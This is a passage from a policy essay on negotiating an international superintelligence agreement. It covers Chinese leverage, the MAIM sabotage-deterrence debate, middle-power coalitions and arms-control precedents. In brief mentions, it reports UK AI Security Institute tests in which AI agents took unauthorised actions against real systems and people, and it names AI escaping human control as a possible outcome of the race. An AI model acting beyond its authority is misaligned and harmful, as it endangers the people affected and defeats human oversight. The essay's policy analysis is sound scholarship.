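China could also threaten to withhold goods that the United States needs. Under Nash's rule, the threat helps China only if carrying it out would hurt the United States more than China. Suppose the United States would lose 0.1 from a cutoff and China would lose 0.05. China's share of the deal would then rise by 0.025, half of the difference.

Rare earths probably pass this test. These 17 metals are used in magnets, electronics and weapons, and China refines roughly 90% of the world's supply. In October 2025, China announced broad new controls on exporting them. After Trump and Xi met later that month, China suspended those controls for a year, while the United States lowered some tariffs and suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to more Chinese companies.

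This is good evidence that control of supplies can win concessions on trade. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because a government that expects ASI to decide the balance of power would accept a lot of economic harm to get it. Chips already in data centres would also keep working after a cut-off. Each time China threatens a cut-off, its customers have more reason to find other suppliers.

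Disrupting the supply of chips would slow AI more directly. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) think powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years (*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*). The obvious place for China to do this is Taiwan, but a blockade there could start the war that an agreement is supposed to prevent.

Issue linkage means tying a concession on one subject to a concession on another. The Nash calculation assumes that the two sides can transfer benefits, and linkage gives them more ways to do so. For instance, China could guarantee supplies of rare earths in return for limits on American AI, and the United States could lower tariffs in return for inspections. But a quarrel about tariffs could then bring down the AI agreement. Chip licences would be especially awkward to trade, since more chips would help China cheat unless inspectors could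 see how it used them.

A side payment is a benefit given to a party so that it accepts terms it would otherwise refuse. Aarne and Petrie suggest that if the leader does not want an equal agreement, the lagging state can offer concessions until the agreement is worth more to the leader than racing. The lagging state could, for example, accept a lower cap on its chips or open its data centres to inspectors first.

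Such offers have a political limit. Salib expects China to refuse a deal that makes it permanently second, but Nash's rule gives China an unequal share at every level of risk in the table. China might more readily make trade concessions, allow early inspections, or accept an unequal limit that expires after a few years than sign a treaty that permanently ranks it below the United States.

### The threat of sabotage

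A lagging state could also threaten to wreck the leader's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the term Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) for the standoff that might result. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other even after being attacked.

According to the argument for MAIM, the rivals of a state close to ASI could not rely on its promises to use the technology peacefully, so they would try to stop the project before it succeeded. They could probably do considerable damage, since frontier data centres are large and hard to hide and many AI companies have poor security. A government that expected this would have less reason to race.

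The proposal also includes an escalation ladder, from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres. Governments would explain the steps in advance so that nobody mistook a limited attack for the start of a war. They could use the threat of these attacks to demand inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a way to hold off dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to a more stable and verifiable arrangement.

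In the worked example, suppose the threat of sabotage cuts the leader's chance of winning to 60% but raises the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 50%, because an attack might lead to war. The threat would raise China's share of a deal from 0.68 to about 0.93 by making failed talks worse for the two sides together. If the talks did fail, the race would be worth 0.75 to them combined, down from 1.05.

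Critics doubt that the threat would work. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) compares the proposal with the usual conditions for deterrence. One is a clear red line, an act that the other side can see and knows will bring a response. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research by thousands of AI systems as an example. MIRI thinks that is too late, because ASI might follow before anyone could react. Developers would also approach the line gradually, and no single step would seem to justify an attack. Inspections would help a state monitor its rival, but under MAIM it gets them by threatening to attack, and it is hard to threaten convincingly over something it cannot yet monitor.

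Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts leave months or years between automated research and ASI. They also think red lines can be vague. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test that threshold. The comparison is limited because a power grid failure would be obvious, whereas automated research could go on for some time inside a data centre before a foreign government was sure of it.

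Sabotage may also only delay a project. MIRI points out that developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy. Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian nuclear equipment, probably hit only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. In tabletop exercises where players acted as the two governments, sabotage often slowed both AI programmes but did not stop them. To do more, a state would have to threaten targets outside AI, which would raise the risk of war. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, add that a state which stops its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it has little reason to stop.

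Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent ASI. Threats against the riskiest methods could push a rival towards safer ones, and the rival would have to spend money and time protecting its project from attack. A lagging state might only need to delay the leader. If it is seven months behind, a six-month delay would remove most of the lead.

According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the main decision-makers would have to share some basic beliefs about sabotage before the threat of it could deter any of them. Security would also have to be at the right level. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that projects need enough protection to keep models away from terrorists and criminals, but not so much that rival governments can no longer watch and damage them.

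In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford argues that MAIM lacks features that make nuclear deterrence stable, including an unmistakable red line. Hendrycks and Khoja say they compared MAIM to nuclear deterrence only as an illustration, since MAIM relies on stopping a project early rather than retaliating afterwards. They also think many critics are describing dangers that exist in any race to ASI. *Against racing to AGI* partly supports them, because it finds a risk of escalation both in a race and under deterrence.

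Fear of sabotage could well make an American government more cautious. It is much less clear that China could get a treaty by openly threatening sabotage, since threats might instead persuade Americans to protect their data centres and develop AI faster. MIRI would set the red lines much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of compute. These are easier to observe, and an agreement could limit them without either side having to attack.

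### When to make the deal

A lagging state has a reason to settle early if it expects to fall further behind. In the example with a 30% risk, the lagging state's share would fall from 0.68 to 0.53 if the leader's chance of winning rose from 80% to 95%. China's government would want a deal soon if it expected the new chip rule to work, but it might prefer to wait if it expected its own chip industry to catch up.

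The leader could also delay a deal in the hope of better terms. If it waited until its chance of winning was 95%, it could raise its share from 1.32 to 1.47. Waiting would be worthwhile only if the chance of a catastrophe in the meantime was below about 11%, and the leader's advantage might shrink instead of growing. Both governments could conclude from the 2026 evidence that waiting would help them, because some measures show China catching up while the new controls may hold it back.

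Early agreements become harder to sustain over time in Gan's model because compute keeps growing during a pause, so a state that broke the agreement would catch up faster each year. The follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it broke the agreement at the start of the pause, about nine months after one year, and fewer than six after two. Cooperation can last for almost 19 months in the main example. Verified safety research by both countries would extend this to more than 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring, without that research, would extend it to almost 32. A lagging state that wanted to offer a longer pause could also accept limits on new chips, which should make the catch-up time shrink more slowly.

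Uncertainty about who will win can make an agreement easier to reach. Suppose two rival states are equal today, but in a year one of them will have a 95% chance of winning, and nobody knows which. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe is 10% and that an equal agreement is worth 1 to each state. Once the stronger state is known, racing will be worth 1.28 to it, so it will refuse equal terms. Today racing is worth only about 0.68 to each, so both would accept equal terms without a side payment.

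A lagging power can bargain for an equal deal only if both governments admit that they might lose the race to ASI. Better information can help when both are overconfident, but it can also end the chance of such a deal by showing one of them that it is well ahead. The United States knows that it leads China by several months and has far more compute, but not whether that is enough to win.

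## What states without frontier AI can do together

China can bargain over ASI because it might win the race to build it, or at least disrupt that race. Most other states can do neither, and the two leading states don't need their consent to build ASI. These other states also rely on foreign companies for the best models, and can lose access suddenly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner, including its own foreign staff, use its Mythos and Fable models. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called the step unprecedented.

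The department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). In *The Moonshot* (2026), the AI policy researcher Anton Leicht attributes the order to worries about cybersecurity at home and thinks officials never seriously considered its effect on allies. If he is right, these states have little influence even over decisions that hurt them badly, though they might have more if they acted together.

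### Middle powers and their laws

Scholars disagree about what makes a state a middle power. Some look at its wealth and armed forces, others at its regional influence, its conduct in international bodies or how its diplomats describe it. Writers on AI usually use the term for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses it more broadly, for jurisdictions that have no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or rules affect how people use AI there. The sample therefore includes Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the group. France also qualifies because its leading developer, Mistral, has not trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

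The definition affects who belongs in a coalition. A coalition to control chips needs the Netherlands, which the study covers only as part of the European Union, while one to win votes needs many poorer countries.

Five researchers searched the laws, official guidance, strategies and draft bills of 19 countries and the EU up to 30 July 2026. They looked for rules on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded where a completed search found nothing. Outside experts checked the results.

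| Finding | Jurisdictions, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Has rules in at least three of the four areas | 16 |
| Has rules in all four | 11 |
| Has more than one provision in every area | 5 |
| Legally requires developers to evaluate their models | 1 (the EU) |

Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and 42 of the 101 documents define the kind of AI they are about. Prohibitions on what people do with AI outnumber prohibitions on what a system can do by nearly four to one. Laws of the first kind can punish misuse, but they would not stop anyone from building ASI. The sample is not random and the study excludes military and national security rules, so it may miss some of the most relevant measures. The study is still good evidence that middle powers have not yet imposed the kind of domestic limits that an ASI treaty would need.

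### Chips and the machines that make them

A few middle powers control supplies that frontier developers cannot easily replace. The Netherlands has ASML's chip-making machines, Taiwan has TSMC's factories, South Korea makes the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japan makes other chip-making equipment. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends that states with industrial strengths specialise in this way, because dominance in one part of the supply chain gives them influence.

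How soon this took effect would depend on what they withheld. Without new ASML machines, chipmakers could not easily expand, but their existing factories would keep running for some time. Without Taiwanese chips or Korean memory, the supply of new AI chips would fall much sooner. As with a Chinese cut-off of rare earths, existing chips would keep working and customers would look for other suppliers. The measure could therefore delay ASI, perhaps by years, but would probably not prevent it.

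The holders would lose their best customers, and the United States could retaliate in other fields. ASML is the clearest test so far. guywj argues in *The Future's Not Set* that its monopoly gave the Dutch almost no leverage in negotiations over export controls and attracted more American pressure. The United States could threaten the Netherlands over security, finance and trade, and the Dutch could not make comparable threats in return. The Dutch government later restricted ASML's sales to China, as Washington wanted.

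The other holders are in an even weaker position. Taiwan relies on American support against China, and Japan and South Korea host American troops. So the states best able to slow an American project are among those that most need American protection. They could more safely withhold supplies from China, but doing so would help the United States win the race rather than end it.

### Data-centre sites and electricity

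Developers need places to connect large data centres to the grid quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States more than $500 million over its lifetime, so a company should be willing to pay at least double American electricity prices to open a year earlier. Countries with spare power and fast permits, such as Norway or Canada, therefore have something valuable to sell.

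According to Chatham House, the United Arab Emirates used its capital, energy and location to win concessions, and a data centre for Stargate, a project led by OpenAI, is under construction in Abu Dhabi. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Leicht suggested that a country could similarly offer a gigawatt of data centres in return for the same access to models that American customers get. He would make the deal with companies instead of the US government, so that the companies had a reason to lobby Washington for the host country.

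This works well for obtaining access but not for stopping a project. If one country refuses a data centre, the developer can build in another. A host could cut the power to a finished site, but it would lose the investment and probably any future ones, and the US government could refuse licences for the chips. The United States already has most of the world's AI compute at home, so even if all other hosts refused together, they would mainly slow the growth of US compute.

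### Markets and regulation

The EU can set conditions for selling AI in its large market. Its AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on developers of models that may pose systemic risks, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this group. Companies sometimes follow EU rules worldwide because that is cheaper than making two versions of a product, a pattern known as the Brussels Effect.

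Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether EU rules for AI would change what companies do in other markets. To follow EU data protection law, companies had to rebuild the systems that stored and processed personal data, which left them little reason to keep a weaker version elsewhere. An AI company can sell the same model everywhere and write additional safety documents only for Europe. But the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for safety measures in the model itself, and training a separate model for each market would be expensive.

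Even on the optimistic view, market rules might do little to constrain ASI development, because a developer could keep its most capable system for its own research and never sell it in Europe. The rules would then affect that system mainly by reducing the income that pays for the research.

Shutting out a leading model would also hurt European companies that use it, and the United States could respond with tariffs or another order like the one in June. Middle powers could make a smaller demand by buying AI together, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) suggests. Joint buyers could insist on safety tests or guaranteed access, and if they were refused, they would only have to choose another supplier.

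### Votes, expertise and mediation

Every state has a vote in the UN General Assembly, and this is the one form of influence that small and poor countries hold on equal terms. Using it takes few resources, although a large donor can threaten to cut aid. But the Assembly cannot force the United States or China to stop developing superintelligence, and either can veto action by the Security Council. Supporters of a call for AI red lines at the UN hope to have agreed limits ready when public concern rises. Those limits could influence the content of a later treaty, but only if the leading states want one.

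Many countries are also absent when international agreements are drafted. Schwab and colleagues count 11 states from outside the Council of Europe that helped negotiate its AI treaty. Five were Latin American, the other six were rich, and none was African.

Expertise gives a few states more regular influence. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported 19 cases, in ten test runs, of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems and people. Such evidence can change a leading state's estimate of the danger and its interest in an agreement. Running an institute like this costs very little compared with cutting off chips. But developers or their government can withhold the models, and almost none of the evaluation bodies in the twenty jurisdictions has the power to act on what it finds.

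Neutral experts might also help two rivals who distrust each other. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), which offers about $10 million for work on the subject, suggests that middle powers could test models and verify agreements. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) studies South Korea, Singapore and India as possible brokers. These countries delay commitments, side with different powers on different issues, and look for common ground between competing sets of rules. A mediator has to stay acceptable to both sides, so a state that joins a chip embargo is unlikely to be accepted as one.

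### A treaty that starts without the superpowers

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, by Amadori, Alfour, Behrens and Miotti, explains why middle powers might take greater risks. Amadori and colleagues expect an unrestrained race to end with one state dominating all others, AI escaping human control, or a war between the superpowers. A middle power could ally with one superpower and hope it wins, a strategy they call the "Vassal's Wager". This succeeds only if the ally wins, keeps control of its AI and avoids a devastating war. Even then, the middle power would have no defence if the winner later ignored its sovereignty.

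Forethought, a research group, recommends something close to this wager. It thinks middle powers should help the United States beat China and use America's need for their help to secure a share of the benefits. Amadori and his colleagues want middle powers to stop the race instead. With the campaign group ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture, they have designed a treaty that middle powers could start without either superpower.

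Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to states outside the treaty, and would restrict imports of AI services from them. If a state continued dangerous research, members would together tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. The treaty would list the red lines and responses in advance, so that outsiders would know what to expect and could not easily single out one member for revenge. This is a joint form of deterrence by sabotage in which members use economic penalties first.

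The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The population condition is harder for rich democracies to meet, because the EU, the UK, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia together have only about 9% of the world's people. The EU and India together would just about meet both.

Suppose a government values a halt to ASI at 100, and its membership would raise the chance of a halt by two percentage points. Joining is then worth only 2 to that government, so an American threat or bribe worth 3 would keep it out, even though it wants the halt very much. A threshold that delays the penalties until enough states have signed would reduce the risk to early members. And if the coalition has a 30% chance of success but would collapse if one member left, staying is worth 30 to that member. But each such member could demand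 favours for staying.

Once the coalition has formed, trade is supposed to make it grow. Each new member makes it more costly to stay outside, until one superpower sees that it could badly weaken the other by joining. The other would then be isolated from almost everyone else. China seems more likely to join first, since it is behind in the AI race. But American allies might then find themselves joining China in an embargo against the United States, and some would surely leave the coalition.

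The treaty's designers admit that timing is another weakness, because economic penalties may not deter a superpower that thinks it is close to ASI. Military threats are a poor substitute. The UK and France have nuclear weapons, but it would be hard to define what stage of AI research would trigger their use, and a nuclear attack cannot start small as a warning. The designers also suggest heavy penalties for members who defect, and they think a government that really expects ASI to end its independence would be hard to bribe. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) makes the related argument that no country has an interest in AI that could wipe out humanity.

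### Building a frontier model together

Middle powers could also try to become competitors. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership modelled partly on Airbus, the European aircraft maker. Members would share computing power, researchers and data, because a frontier model costs about the same to train however many countries use it. According to the paper, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China.

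Compute is the main obstacle. In October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in known clusters, while the other six members of the G7 together had 79,000. The EU plans five sites with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. Leicht thinks a serious project would need about 3 million newer chips.

He puts the total cost at roughly $500 billion over four years. That includes up to $300 billion for chips and data centres, $65 billion for staff, and $80 billion for subsidies and payments to keep the support of the public and the host regions. The EU, Canada and Australia would be the most likely founders. The UK, Japan and South Korea might prefer their own deals with Washington.

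The United States could stop the project by refusing to sell it chips. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which members threaten to withhold chip-making machines and raw materials if that happens. This is a more realistic use of their leverage over chips than demanding a halt to ASI, because the United States would only have to keep selling chips, which Nvidia would want to do. He still expects governments to be unwilling to bear the cost.

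A joint model would strengthen its owners' position in negotiations on ASI, but it would also add another competitor whose work an agreement would have to limit. Their governments might become less willing to accept limits after spending $500 billion on the model.

### Leicht's critique and the replies

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), Leicht argues that safety advocates should stop trying to influence American and Chinese AI development through other countries. He expects developers to call on the US government whenever an EU rule becomes a serious burden, and he sees no way that Washington would let the UN decide what it does on AI. He praises the ControlAI and Conjecture plan for describing honestly what a halt would require, but thinks its members would have strong reasons to defect and no safe way to back out. He concedes that states in the chip supply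 chain have real leverage, but says using it would be "economically suicidal".

He also thinks the attempts do harm, because they lead Americans to see AI safety as a foreign scheme to control their economy and middle powers to see it as a demand to sacrifice their own interests. He would rather help middle powers defend themselves against AI-enabled crime and attacks, and protect their workers' incomes. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) says that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

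In reply, guywj says that nobody has seriously tried to combine the levers. ASML alone may be weak, but Dutch machines, Korean memory, Japanese equipment and Canadian energy might be strong together. Such a coalition would cost far less than a $500 billion project and could be a trial run for one. The United States could still win over its members one at a time. The coalition would also be seeking access to American models, and a demand to stop building ASI would meet much more resistance.

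Schwab and colleagues agree that individual middle powers cannot write binding treaties that constrain frontier developers, but think these states can build the institutions that such treaties would need. Middle powers can also close gaps in their own laws before countries agree on which abilities to prohibit.

Leicht is probably right that middle powers cannot force an unwilling United States to stop. But his argument is weaker if Washington comes to fear ASI, because it would then want help stopping others. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could enforce a halt even if some countries stayed out. If the United States joined, Dutch and Korean suppliers could cut off a third country's project without fearing American retaliation.

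States without frontier AI could seriously delay a leading state's project against its will only by jointly cutting off its supply of chips, memory and chip-making machines, and the states that control those supplies would have to accept heavy losses. States can use their data-centre sites and markets to obtain access to models or some safety conditions. They can use their votes, expertise and mediation to join the negotiations, where they may influence the terms but cannot veto the result.

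## What earlier negotiations between unequal states show

Arguments for and against an ASI agreement have so far relied mostly on models, but governments have bargained over dangerous technologies from unequal positions before. Six of those negotiations give some evidence of when a weaker side gets an agreement and when the parties keep it.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it still had fewer than 20 a year later. The Soviet Union had larger armies in Europe, and in August 1945 Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb.

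American officials wanted to stop others from getting the bomb without giving up their own too early. In March 1946 a group of experts that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer proposed a UN authority that would control the world's uranium, run every dangerous nuclear plant, and spread the plants across several countries so that no state would be helpless if the system collapsed. The financier Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan at the UN, made this proposal more hawkish, according to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). He wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. In his speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he also insisted that no great power should be able to veto the punishment of violators.

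Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with states destroying all atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect. Each country would set its own penalties, and the veto would stay. The US commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, thought his government was asking too much. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with: the Americans did not know how far Soviet scientists had got or how much uranium the country had. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue.

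The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged no concessions. In December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's American proposals while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked them. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. By 1959 the two countries together had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

In the payoff model, the weaker side always prefers an equal agreement to a race. Stalin preferred to race because he expected to catch up and apparently did not fear an arms race. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's personal papers, describes him as following the talks closely but mainly wanting to deny the United States any political gain from its nuclear monopoly. His engineers were still struggling with their first experimental reactor, although the Carnegie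 Endowment describes him as close to having a bomb. His confidence therefore influenced his decision more than his actual progress did.

The Americans were overconfident too. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. One US war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. Washington was secretly trying to buy up the world's high-grade uranium, and officials doubted that the Soviet Union could make do with poorer ore. Two senior American science advisers had warned more accurately in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Both governments therefore expected to do well without a deal, which left little room for one. The uranium episode also suggests that chip controls may not hold back China for long.

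Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked to Stalin like a threat to Soviet survival, partly because they could have revealed targets for a preventive attack, which several American generals and commentators were calling for at the time.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968

By 1968 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had tested nuclear weapons. The two superpowers wanted to stop other states from getting them, and the Soviet Union worried especially about West Germany. States without the bomb wanted civilian nuclear technology, some assurance that their neighbours would not get the bomb either, and a promise that the nuclear powers would disarm.

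The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), sets out a bargain between unequal states. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them (Article II) and accept international inspections (Article III). In return they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy and can share in the technology (Article IV). All parties promise to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament (Article VI), but the article contains no numbers or dates. The treaty also fixes the unequal status of its members, since only those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 count as nuclear powers, and each of them can block any amendment. The weaker states had one means of pressure, because the treaty was to run for 25 years before its members decided how long to extend it. They gave this up in 1995, when the members extended the treaty indefinitely.

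About 190 states belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty is only part of the reason the number is so low, because American protection also gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build a bomb. Finke points out that no earlier international body had gained as much control through a voluntary agreement as the nuclear inspectors did.

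The nuclear powers kept their side of the bargain much less well. Their arsenals grew until the mid-1980s, and all five still have nuclear weapons. The treaty's review conference in May 2026 deadlocked over Iran, the third in a row to fail over a regional dispute, according to Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds continuing disputes over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the three parts of the original bargain. This record should worry anyone who copies Article VI. The draft treaty in Miotti (2023), *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, borrows from the NPT and includes a very similar promise to negotiate in good faith on measures against an AI arms race.

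The NPT shows that many states will accept a permanently lower rank. Most of them had no realistic prospect of building a bomb or had a nuclear-armed protector. India, which could build a bomb and had a nuclear-armed rival, refused to sign a treaty it considered discriminatory. Pakistan and Israel also stayed out, and North Korea joined but later left. China and France joined only in 1992, as recognised nuclear powers. In the AI race, China's position is closer to India's than to a typical non-nuclear member's, which supports Salib's view that China would refuse a deal that made it permanently second.

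### The Biological Weapons Convention, 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union both developed biological weapons after the Second World War. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive programme without asking for anything in return. His advisers thought such weapons had little military use for a nuclear power and might give poorer countries a cheap means of mass killing.

Britain and the United States wanted a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union wanted to ban chemical weapons at the same time and did not want foreign inspectors on its territory. In 1971 it agreed to leave chemical weapons for later, and the Western governments accepted a treaty without inspections. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

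Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian biotechnology organisation. It employed tens of thousands of people and worked on weapons based on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a violation but had no proof. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992.

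The Biological Weapons Convention now has 189 parties. Governments can easily join a treaty when nobody checks compliance, so this number is poor evidence that they comply. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a particularly worrying precedent for AI, because it used the same skills and equipment as legitimate medical research.

### American and Soviet limits on missiles

In the early 1960s the United States was far ahead in long-range missiles. When President Johnson proposed limits on missile defences in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, turned him down. Talks began in 1969, after the Soviet Union had nearly caught up. By 1972 it had more missile launchers, while the United States had more warheads and bombers.

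The Americans wanted to stop the Soviet build-up, and the Soviet leaders wanted recognition as equals. Neither wanted to pay for a race in missile defences, which would also have led each side to build more missiles to get through the other's defences. In the SALT agreements of 1972, the two countries froze the number of missile launchers and limited each side to two missile-defence sites. Each side checked compliance with its own satellites and other "national technical means", and promised not to interfere with the other's.

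These agreements held for years, but they limited launchers and not warheads, so both countries put more warheads on each missile and their arsenals kept growing. A cap on training computation could have the same weakness if developers improved their algorithms instead. Later treaties made deeper cuts. Under a 1987 treaty on shorter-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846, which shows that near-equals can agree to unequal cuts. The START treaty of 1991 reduced long-range weapons and had detailed inspections, and Finke thinks it may be the closest precedent for limits on AI. Its successor, New START, expired in 2026 and nothing has replaced it.

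As ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* argues, SALT shows that even bitter rivals can cooperate on questions of survival, but the Soviet Union, the weaker rival, first spent more than twenty years catching up. Zaidi and Dafoe likewise list equal military power among the few changes that might have saved the Baruch Plan. A state that is behind in AI might not have twenty years to catch up, and if the first ASI gave its owner decisive power, the two sides might never reach a stable balance.

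### The Montreal Protocol, 1987

Rich countries made and used most of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. The United States had already banned most CFC sprays and wanted other countries to make cuts too. European governments, whose companies exported CFCs, wanted weaker limits. China and India used little, but they planned to produce millions of refrigerators and did not see why they should pay for a problem others had caused. Growth in their CFC use could have cancelled out everyone else's cuts, which gave them bargaining power.

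In the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve CFC use by the end of the century and gave developing countries ten extra years. They also agreed to stop trading CFCs with countries that stayed out. China and India still did not join. In 1990 the members agreed to phase out CFCs completely and set up a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover poorer countries' costs of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

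The Montreal Protocol now has 198 parties, which have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls. In 2018 scientists measuring the air reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Other researchers also used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China, exposing the cheating without inspecting any factories. The emissions soon fell again.

The Montreal Protocol is the best historical case for side payments, and for the trade penalties that ControlAI and Conjecture want middle powers to use. But the largest economies imposed the protocol's penalties together, while a middle-power coalition would have to impose penalties on those economies. The bargain was also cheap, since the protocol's fund had a first three-year budget of at most $240 million and chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs.

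### Bans made without the main powers

In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons completely. None of them had nuclear weapons, and all nine states that did wanted to keep them. The treaty's supporters wanted to make nuclear weapons illegitimate, and many were frustrated by the slow pace of disarmament under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They had nothing to offer the nuclear powers, so they only exchanged promises with one another.

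Finke counts 95 signatories, none of which has nuclear weapons. The treaty's first review conference opened on 30 November 2026 with an appeal from the UN secretary-general for more countries to ratify (allAfrica, *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'*, 2026). Members agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear tests but put off creating a trust fund (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026). Unlike the NPT conference in May, the meeting ended with a joint declaration, according to the headline *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), but agreeing on disarmament is easier when the states that would have to disarm are absent.

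The 1997 treaty against landmines achieved more. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but members destroyed more than 50 million stored mines, and the legal trade in them almost ended. Mines are cheap weapons that most armies could do without, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states still decided to leave in 2025 because they feared a Russian attack. The leading developers of ASI value it far more than mines, and if the United States and China stayed out of a ban, its members would have almost nothing of their own to destroy.

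### The conditions that recur

The table compares five possible conditions for agreement with what happened in each case. A case counts in favour of a condition if the condition and an agreement were both present or both absent. "Agreement" means one that included the main powers.

| Condition | Result to explain | For | Against | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leading states wanted the limit for their own reasons | Agreement | All six | None | None |
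| The main parties were about equal | Agreement | Baruch Plan, missiles, nuclear ban | NPT, Montreal | Biological weapons |
| The weaker side received a practical benefit | Agreement | Baruch Plan, NPT, Montreal | Missiles, biological weapons | Nuclear ban |
| Outsiders lost trade or technology | Nearly all states joined | NPT, Montreal, nuclear ban | Biological weapons | Baruch Plan, missiles |
| The parties could check one another | They mostly kept their promises | NPT, Montreal, missiles, biological weapons | None | Baruch Plan, nuclear ban |

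Some of these entries are judgements. American support for the Baruch Plan, for instance, was real but weak, since many officials backed it only on terms under which the United States gave up little. Six well-known cases also cannot show how likely an ASI agreement is. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that even the Baruch Plan is a single case whose outcome one large shock could have changed, and they recommend studying how the participants reasoned rather than relying on that outcome.

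Weaker states did not obtain a limit that the leading states did not want in any of the six cases. This supports Leicht's doubts about middle powers, and it fits the payoff model, in which the leader's willingness to sign depends largely on its view of the danger. But once leaders want a limit, inequality does not rule out an agreement. The NPT and the Montreal Protocol both included very unequal states, and the weaker ones received something useful early on. The agreements without such benefits were between the superpowers, which could exchange similar restrictions.

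Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly kept the promises that inspectors could check, while the nuclear powers did little to keep their vague promise to disarm, which no inspectors checked.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

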